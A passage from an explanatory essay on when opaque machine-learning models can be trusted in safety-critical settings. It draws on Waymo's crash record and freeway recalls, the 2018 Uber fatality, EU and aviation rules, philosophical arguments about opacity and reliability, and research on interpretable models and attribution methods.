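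This is a better argument against black-box models than the general complaint that they can't be trusted. When Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in 2020, they observed that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance before a car operates, which makes road testing more important. If engineers understood a network well enough to justify a high θ, they would need fewer test miles. But engineers can also raise θ without understanding the network, by using simulations or an independent backup.

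### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, now has enough miles to test some of this. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
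| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The published figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death, instead of 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences of this size. But the advantage varies with the kind of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, while front-to-rear crashes were down only 48%.

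Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government and methods published in peer-reviewed journals. The human figures come mostly from police records. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Remote staff can also advise a car that encounters something unusual. The record therefore measures the whole service, including its maps and staff, in the places Waymo chose. It is strong evidence that the service causes fewer injuries there than human driving would.

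Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different problem in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer on the road, whereas the test-set guarantee covers one frozen model. Waymo answers that the recent miles outweigh the older ones, and that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for firm conclusions. Both points are right, so the record supports trust in how Waymo develops its cars more directly than trust in its current software.

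There is much less evidence on deaths. The 271 million miles almost exactly match Kalra and Paddock's figure, but theirs assumed no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the distance too short for a statistical comparison. A rough calculation is still possible from the three or so crashes with serious injury or death. If none of them was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is about the national death rate. The limit rises to 2.9 if all three were fatal. The comparison with the national rate is loose, because that rate counts people killed rather than fatal crashes and includes every kind of road. Even so, the injury record clearly cannot simply substitute for a fatality record.

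Waymo also offers indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Results like these could justify a higher θ, to the extent that the simulation matches real driving.

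### The freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's spokesman as saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

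Waymo had already had a chance to fix this. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions, a pause in freeway rides and a recall of thousands of cars. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes the recall to cars driving past signs that closed the ramps. Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that after the November incidents Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

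Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they add nothing to the count of injury crashes. The published comparison would have left them out anyway because it excludes freeways. The regulator had good reason to judge the hazard before it hurt anyone. A low average crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety in a particular situation on another kind of road, and road workers have no protection if a car comes through the cones.

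The incidents also show that a fleet is a poor source of independent trials. Human drivers respond to a confusing closure in many different ways, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, as three did at Burlingame. Engineers would have learned little about other closures from ten more cars arriving at that one. A car can follow even a simple rule such as "do not enter a closed lane" only after recognising that the lane is closed.

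### The Tempe crash

The best-known death in a self-driving test resulted from a gap in the knowledge about people that the designers had built into the system. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

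The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, so she was more than 100 metres ahead, and the braking formula gives a braking distance of about 27 metres on a dry road. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had made no provision for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded her earlier movements when predicting where she would go next, so it did not predict that her steady walk would take her into the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to keep the car from braking for false alarms.

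The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. The missing knowledge, which any adult could have supplied, was therefore a damaging cause but one of several.

The Uber case supports adding prior knowledge, but some of the knowledge that engineers had already put into the system was incomplete and some was dangerous. Investigators could establish what went wrong from the recorded labels and predicted paths, without interpreting a neural network. The faults they found were largely in decisions that Uber's engineers had written down, including ideas about where pedestrians belong and how long to wait before braking.

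### What laws and standards require

The main European rules for high-risk AI require evidence of performance and enough information for people to use a system properly, but not a model whose workings people can understand.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, and can override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. How much explanation "sufficiently transparent" implies is open to argument,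 but a well-documented black box could meet Article 13, because interpreting an output is a weaker demand than following how the model produced it.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to existing vehicle and aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

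For cars, the closest technical document is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It extends earlier vehicle safety standards to AI components. Manufacturers who follow it turn the car's safety goals into requirements for the AI, manage the training and test data against those requirements, analyse how the component could fail, test it and monitor it on the road. Explainability is one way they can support their argument that the component is safe.

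The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest towards interpretability. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and includes objectives for explaining a system to the engineers and investigators who examine it and to the crew who use it. Where developers may be unable to explain a model's workings well enough, the guidance allows other ways of limiting the risk. Developers must also give numerical bounds on how well the model generalises. A bound accurate to a percentage point, like the one for 18,400 images, would be of little use against a target of one failure in a billion hours. A network would therefore need other safeguards before it could perform a function whose failure destroys the aircraft.

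California's regulator has likewise asked for evidence of performance. It will keep Waymo off the freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### The assurance case

No single test is enough to show that a dangerous system is safe, so developers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Developers break the main claim into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence supports it. Waymo uses a safety case to explain why it considers a version of its system safe enough to release, then checks that judgement against crash statistics after release.

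For the stop-or-drive network, the main claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on dry city streets below 50 km/h. One supporting claim would be that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, supported by a test on independent images from those streets. Another would be that radar catches most of the pedestrians the camera misses. The evidence for that claim has to include tests of the camera and radar together, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave. The case would also need to show that the car detects rain or snow and stops somewhere safe, because the main claim covers only dry streets.

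Varshney and Alemzadeh take four safety strategies from older branches of engineering. Designers can remove a hazard altogether, leave a margin of safety, make the system fail safely, or add safeguards around it such as audits and training. They count interpretable models under the first, because a person who can read the model can find a harmful pattern and remove it. A post hoc explanation does not offer the same assurance, because it is not the rule the model uses. The other three strategies can work with a black box. For example, a car that keeps a longer distance than the formula requires has a margin of safety if the network makes a decision late.

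Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue more strongly against opacity, saying that opaque models make it hard to build the assurance arguments that safety-critical systems need. They built a readable model to warn operators of an underwater cable-laying machine about dangerous loads. They wrote experts' beliefs about the causes into the model's inputs, then checked, cable by cable, whether the fitted weights agreed with each belief. A reviewer can inspect the evidence on each belief separately. A black box may still have an assurance case, but its author has to rely more on tests, backups and limits on use.

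An assurance case covers only the hazards that its developers thought to list. If Uber's engineers had been required to write down the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings, a reviewer would probably have rejected it. Reviewers can't reject an assumption that developers never noticed making, so developers also need to monitor the system in use and revise the case when an incident contradicts it.

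## Whether justified trust requires understanding the model

An assurance case for a black-box model relies on tests, backups and limits on use. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can justify believing the model's outputs, or whether somebody must also understand the model. Their dispute concerns the third claim in the argument against black boxes, that when errors would be grave, nobody should trust a model they cannot inspect.

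### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the central term, epistemic opacity, in a 2004 book and defined it formally in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, explains this with Humphreys's comparison to mathematical proof. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line and see which steps the theorem depends on. Nobody can do that for a large computation, because it has too many steps. Humphreys thought speed caused the problem, since a computation slow enough for a person to check each step would no longer be opaque. Scientists need the speed, so he concluded that they must stop insisting on transparency.

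By this definition, even a simulation computed from well-known equations is opaque. Eric Winsberg, who writes about climate models, uses a more worrying sense of the word, in which a model is opaque if the people who build it do not fully know which of its features account for its successes and failures. Doboszewski and Elder find this second kind of opacity in simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers built these simulations from the physics of gravity and magnetised gas, then compared them with eleven facts established by observation. Six simulations seemed to get all eleven right at first, but each failed at least one test after longer runs, so none passed them all. The astronomers cannot say with confidence which assumptions are to blame. Building physical laws into a model therefore does not guarantee that its makers will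 know why it fails.

### The argument that trust needs interpretability

Scorzato argues that people cannot plausibly assess a model's reliability unless it is interpretable. His reasoning has four premises:

1. Every estimate of a model's errors rests on assumptions that data cannot fully justify.
2. To judge those assumptions, people must be able to state them and compare them with alternatives.
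3. This becomes harder as the assumptions become more complex.
4. As far as anyone knows, a deep network's assumptions include all its weights, or else its starting weights and all its training data.

The first premise follows from underdetermination. Scorzato distinguishes statistical errors, whose distribution is known, from systematic errors, such as those caused by a distorted sensor or a wrong model. Engineers can estimate systematic errors only by making further assumptions about what might be wrong.

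The second premise reflects the fact that scientists judge a prediction's uncertainty partly by looking at what rival models predict. If the serious rivals put a car's braking distance between 24 and 27 metres, that range is a reasonable guide. But somebody has to decide which rivals are serious. Bayesian methods can weigh the models within a chosen class, but they cannot justify the choice of class. Scorzato argues that scientists consider the models that offer the best compromises between accuracy and simplicity. When a model consists of a few equations, there are few such rivals. A network with a hundred million weights has countless variants that are no more complex, and nobody can check which of them belong in the class. As a result, the range of predictions is wider and its limits are less certain.

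The fourth premise, that a network's weights count as assumptions, is the least obvious. Scorzato counts them because researchers have found no simple set of rules that makes a network's behaviour independent of details such as its starting weights. If they found such rules, only the rules would count as assumptions. He contrasts this with physics simulations that use random numbers, where practitioners have diagnostic checks for whether the result has settled. The differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one network support him on this point.

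Scorzato calls a model interpretable when its assumptions are simple enough to know and review, even if no one can follow its every step. A physicist cannot follow the millions of operations in a simulation, for example, but a few equations determine them all. This definition answers Humphreys's worry about the number of steps.

He also makes an exception for outputs that people can check by other means. If a network suggests a drug and a laboratory then tests it, the result's reliability depends on the laboratory. The exception does not cover a car that has to brake immediately, or searches in which missed cases matter. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network trained on asteroid trails found by volunteers to look for more trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. It reported 2,487 new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701. Their check removed false finds but could not show how many asteroids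 the network had missed.

Scorzato's argument is weak for a frozen network in familiar conditions. The test-set guarantee assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanged source, and that assumption is equally simple whether the model has three rules or a hundred million weights. His objection that future cases may not resemble past ones applies to simple models too.

The argument is stronger for unfamiliar conditions. The braking formula contains the grip μ, so an engineer can see that a figure for dry roads will be wrong in the rain. Scientists usually state a model's limits in measurable quantities like this one, and they can withhold predictions outside those limits. Developers of deep networks almost never state such limits, because they do not know which features the network has learned. Scorzato treats all this as a matter of degree. He does not dismiss deep networks for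 being complex, since most of their tasks have no simpler scientific model.

### The argument that reliability is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed the main opposing view, computational reliabilism, in 2018. They adapted it from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can rely on their eyesight in good light, for example, without knowing how the eye works. The argument runs:

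1. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time.
3. People can have good evidence of this without following how the algorithm works.

They can therefore be justified in believing a black box. Durán (2025) gives the fullest statement of this view in *Beyond transparency*, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. "Most of the time" refers to how the algorithm tends to perform over the range of cases it might be given, and a good past record is only evidence of that tendency.

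Durán calls the evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts it into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, and how well engineers wrote and maintained the program.
- **Scientific practice** includes the expert knowledge, concepts and theories that went into the model.
- **Social construction of reliability** includes replication, trials and debate, through which other people come to accept or reject the results.

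His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical papers and drug data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment. Its search method had a good record, which is evidence of the first type, and it used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which is evidence of the second. Other doctors then warned that the drug could leave some patients open to other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on its use. Durán thinks all three types are needed, and an engineer can use his list to decide what evidence to collect. But he does not say how to weigh the types or what to do when they conflict, so the list can't be used to decide when there is enough evidence.

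The third premise is the controversial one. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend it by objecting to the use of a second program to explain the first. Users would need a reason to believe the explanation, and if the second program is opaque too, they are no better off. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to models that are readable from the start, like Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on such models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Rudin's finding that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones is a partial answer.

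Durán and Jongsma also contradict themselves. They argue that trust does not require transparency, but then add transparency to their list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". Durán's later chapter drops the requirement.

The best-known support for the third premise comes from medicine. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often have good reason to use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Evidence from patients justified using both drugs. But some treatments that doctors adopted because of plausible theories about their mechanisms later failed in trials.

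The comparison with aspirin shows that it can be reasonable to rely on something without understanding it, but the comparison has limits. The aspirin sold in pharmacies is the same molecule that was tested in trials, whereas developers keep retraining their networks after testing them. Doctors also know much about how bodies absorb and break down drugs, so they can often guess which patients a new drug might harm. Engineers have much less knowledge to help them guess which images a network will misclassify.

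### The network that sorted faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They had more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group gets a higher "criminal" score than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Durán misreads this figure as meaning that the network had classified about 95% of faces correctly. A network with this AUC might classify only about 88% of each group correctly.

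The score was still impressive, and Wu and Zhang tried to rule out other explanations for it. They allowed for differences in lighting, angle and clothing. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

The test with random labels shows that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. But randomising the labels breaks every connection between photographs and labels, including any shortcut, so the test cannot show that the original connection had anything to do with crime. The original labels are also a poor measure of criminality, because they depend on what the law forbids and whom the police catch.

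Durán concludes that the network did well on technical performance but had no support from scientific practice. Neither the network nor its makers drew on any theory of why people commit crimes. He presents this as a success for reliabilism and a failure for transparency. This is unfair to transparency, because he treats the AUC as something learned by looking inside the network, when anybody could calculate it from the outputs alone. A person who could see that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have a good reason to reject it, as Durán partly concedes in a footnote. The example discredits trust based on test scores alone, which Scorzato also rejects.

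The example also raises a difficulty for reliabilism, because Durán needs to know something about crime to reject the network. One of his indicators therefore involves understanding, though of the subject and not of the network's workings. The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a related distinction in her work on what scientists can learn from opaque models. She thinks understanding is limited less by a model's complexity than by what Doboszewski and Elder, quoting her, call "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. The asteroid network had a well-supported link to its subject because astronomers already knew that asteroids leave trails in images. The face network had no such link, although its weights were just as hard to interpret as the asteroid network's.

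Durán allows that people can still be justified in believing a system with no theory built into it if others test its outputs, for example in clinical trials. Scorzato's exception covers the same cases, so they agree about outputs that somebody checks, and about the face network. They disagree about a network with a good record, on a subject people understand well, whose outputs nobody can check in time, such as one that recognises pedestrians.

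### Reliable for which cases

An algorithm can be reliable for one population and unreliable for another. If the face network correctly classified 88% of criminals and 88% of non-criminals wherever the police used it, about 83% of its "criminal" verdicts would be correct among Wu and Zhang's photographs. In a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only about 7% would be correct, because there would be so many innocent people that the 12% misclassified would outnumber the criminals it identified.

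Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, turns this into an objection to reliabilism. He takes up Krishnan's (2020) question of how a doctor should adjust her confidence when an opaque model disagrees with her, since she cannot question it as she could a colleague. A reliabilist would suggest deferring to whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the model. Hatherley replies that which one is more reliable can depend on the group of patients used to compare them, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group over another.

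For example, suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of 900 patients with the common form of a disease and 60% of 100 patients with a rare form, while a doctor correctly diagnoses 90% of the common cases and 85% of the rare ones. The model is more accurate overall, at 91.5% to 89.5%, but the doctor is much better with the rare form. If something in a patient's history points to the rare form, the narrower comparison is the relevant one. But narrower groups contain fewer test cases, so their accuracy is less certain. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 cases determine an accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, and 100 cases only to within about 14. Somebody also has to know enough about the disease to choose the right groups.

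Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, partly answer the objection. They define reliability for a stated task, and their indicators of it include results for subgroups and tests under foreseeable changes. Stating the task matters as much as stating the population. Durán discusses a risk model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate because hospitals already gave these patients extra care, so using it to decide who could do without that care would have been dangerous.

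### After a change in conditions or an update

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong account of trust in neural networks. In a 2020 talk he argued that a single terrible error can be reason enough to stop trusting an algorithm, even if such errors are too rare to affect its error rate. Durán replies that the error may have been bad luck, and proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test will seldom show that a neural network's error was bad luck, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image every time.

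For systematic errors, Durán proposes treating an algorithm as reliable only under certain conditions. His example is face recognition during the pandemic, when many people wore surgical masks. Users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers fix the program. This is sensible, but users have to know which conditions matter. In Durán's example, they know that the program measures distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, so they can expect masks to cause errors. Without that knowledge, someone would have to think of testing the program on masked faces, or wait for it to make mistakes.

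The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Durán also discusses, shows how useful such knowledge can be. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the software reserved for it. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers could have found the limit by reading the code and comparing it with the planned flight, but nobody did. Had the software been a deep network, they could not have read such a limit from its weights and would have had to rely on simulating the new flight.

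Updates cause a similar problem even when conditions stay the same. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930. The new version may have corrected 80 of the old mistakes while making 50 new ones. A doctor who had learned when to rely on the old version would be wrong to rely on the new one in those 50 cases. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which teams of people and models did markedly worse after an update, until the people had relearned how the model behaved.

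Developers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 850 out of 900, or 94%. A reliabilist can treat each version as a new process and retest it to restore the evidence about average accuracy. But the doctor can't learn which cases have changed from the new average, or from post hoc explanations, which describe only the current version. Ferrario and colleagues include records of each version and notices to users among their indicators. These help if updates are rare, but if developers update a model every other day, neither they nor the doctors can keep up.

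### Who answers for the model

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects to replacing trust with reliability at all. Much research is done by teams in which no member can check everything, so scientists have to trust each other. Koskinen distinguishes this trust from reliance on an instrument, which cannot betray anyone. The literature she discusses holds that scientists may use instruments they do not understand as long as somebody trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility for them. Nobody can meet the requirement of understanding for a deep network. She concludes that no existing account fits both the way scientists now use AI and the trust their collaboration depends on.

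Her condition exposes a weakness in one of Durán and Jongsma's comparisons. They point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding them. But engineers understand the scanners, and a hospital can consult them. Medicines are a better comparison, because for many years nobody knew how aspirin worked. Drug companies could still answer for the purity of their tablets and the honesty of their trials. This suggests that a responsible person has to understand the evidence for a product, but not necessarily its mechanism. Someone responsible for a neural network would have to answer for the test data, the stated conditions of use and every update, and would need the authority to withdraw the network when those conditions no longer hold.

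## What people find when they inspect models

Reading a model can reveal an error that no test on similar data would catch. The most often cited example is a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, had 0.77. A third method, less accurate than the network, produced written rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

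This is the case Durán discusses, in which asthma, a dangerous condition, looked safe because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because they came from the same records. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients died after intensive care and 30% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% would match the test data almost perfectly, while one that predicts 30% would look badly wrong. Yet a doctor needs the 30% figure before sending someone home. A larger test set from the same source would not have helped, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

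The researchers chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight they could change, over the neural network. They never found the asthma pattern inside the network, but inferred that it must be there because a cruder method had learned it from the same data. They knew how to retrain the network to remove that pattern, but worried that the network might have learned similar ones that nobody had thought of, for instance about pregnant women, who may also receive more aggressive treatment.

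### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

A doctor can look at each curve separately. The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so a patient with both and nothing else unusual scores −0.85, or a risk of 30%. The full model also had ten terms for pairs of measurements, which the researchers displayed as heat maps. It reached an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, against 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

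The asthma curve again showed lower risk where it should have shown higher risk. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain had the same error, probably for the same reason, and the rules of the 1990s had not revealed either of these. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because whoever compiled the records had entered every normal heart rate as zero, leaving no patients in that range.

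Doctors can repair such a model by flattening or redrawing a curve. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem, because other columns, such as wheezing, could carry part of the same information. He adds that the asthma pattern is an error only for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets, including the pneumonia records, and found that different methods revealed different patterns in the same data. A doctor who finds nothing strange in one model therefore can't conclude that the data contain no other misleading patterns. Someone also has to recognise a strange pattern as an error. The asthma rule is easy to question, but Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether a jump in risk at age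 86 came from the way doctors treat very old patients or from chance.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The pneumonia model was no less accurate for being interpretable, and Rudin thinks this is common. She calls the belief that interpretability must reduce accuracy a "myth" and argues that interpreting a model often helps make the next version more accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it, which benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure.

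On fixed datasets, the loss in accuracy now looks larger than it did when she wrote. TabArena is a public benchmark of prediction from tables, such as customer or patient records. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built it from 51 datasets, which they chose by hand from more than a thousand. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the results for 99 methods as of October 2026. One measure of a method is how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, averaged across the datasets.

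| Method | Type | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Network trained in advance on many tables | 3.3% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 15.1% |
| LightGBM | Hundreds of decision trees added together | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 33.8% |

The explainable boosting machine is a newer version of the pneumonia model. A gap of 20.6% means, for example, that if it has an AUC of 0.900, the best method has about 0.921. Its rating implies that LightGBM beats it on about 71% of datasets and LimiX-2 on about 98%. This readable model therefore comes fairly close to the methods that were standard when Rudin made her case. It almost always loses to the best recent methods, though often by an amount that may not matter to the user.

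Readable models do better in some other comparisons, partly because of which models are compared. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a neural network with readable features that scored within 0.02 of XGBoost, another sum of decision trees, on six of seven datasets. Plain logistic regression fell behind by more than 0.4 on three of them. Which readable model is used can therefore matter more than whether the model is readable, and there is no simple rule for choosing one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and searches for short equations tended to do best at predicting quantities, but no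 method led consistently at choosing between two classes.

These findings don't settle which kind of model copes better with new situations. Erickson and colleagues deliberately excluded datasets with distribution shifts from TabArena, so it would rank a pneumonia model that relies on the asthma pattern above one in which that pattern had been corrected.

Images are harder, since a reader would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model to get around this. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour or the narrowing of a knee joint, and a second step predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A doctor who disagrees with the predicted narrowing can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. On bird photographs, the best version classified about 80% correctly, compared with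 82.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary network. It also lost less accuracy when the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds.

One drawback is that people must label the concepts in the training images. The step from pixels to concepts also remains a black box. Later researchers found that the concept scores can carry extra information. For example, the difference between wing-colour scores of 0.61 and 0.63 may mean nothing to a reader, but the second step can use it if it reflects the background. An engineer who reads "wing: brown" would then see only part of the information the model uses.

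### Explanations added after training

Post hoc explanations are meant to give some of the same insight without changing the model. Rudin objects that they "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can imitate its scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

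Her argument shows that such explanations are imperfect, but they may still be good enough to find errors. Researchers have tested this mostly on attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest one uses the gradient, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a network's "stop" score depends only on h, the height of a pedestrian in pixels. The score rises steadily from 0 at h = 0 to 1 at h = 50 and then stays at 1. For a pedestrian 100 pixels tall, the gradient is zero because one more pixel does not change the score, so the explanation gives the pedestrian no credit.

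Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, avoids this in four steps:

1. Choose a baseline that stands for the absence of the feature, here h = 0.
2. Move from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, here from 0 to 100.
3. Average the gradient along the way. It is 1/50 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/100.
4. Multiply the average by the distance travelled: 100 × 1/100 = 1.

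The pedestrian now gets full credit for the score of 1. With many inputs, the method gives each one a share of the credit, and the shares always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. This property is called completeness.

Two networks can get the same complete attribution and still behave differently. Another network's score might stay at 0 until h = 99 and then jump to 1 at h = 100. The pedestrian again gets a credit of exactly 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1. But if a lamp post hides two pixels, the car still brakes with the first network but not with the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. For reasonably flexible models, any attribution method that is complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions about the model's behaviour,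 such as how it responds to small changes or whether it relies on a spurious feature. A method is linear if its credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their credits. The theorem also covers SHAP, another popular method.

The theorem proves that these methods can fail, but not how often they do in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. For example, an engineer can check whether a slightly hidden pedestrian still triggers the brakes by hiding a few of the pedestrian's pixels and running the model. This black-box test is a better way to answer the question than relying on the explanation.

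### Tests of the explanations themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that any attribution map of an image should pass. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't reveal what the network learned.

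Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a method whose maps look especially crisp, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers had randomised the network. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The plus and minus signs in its maps changed almost at once, but the bird in the picture was still visible after several layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself.

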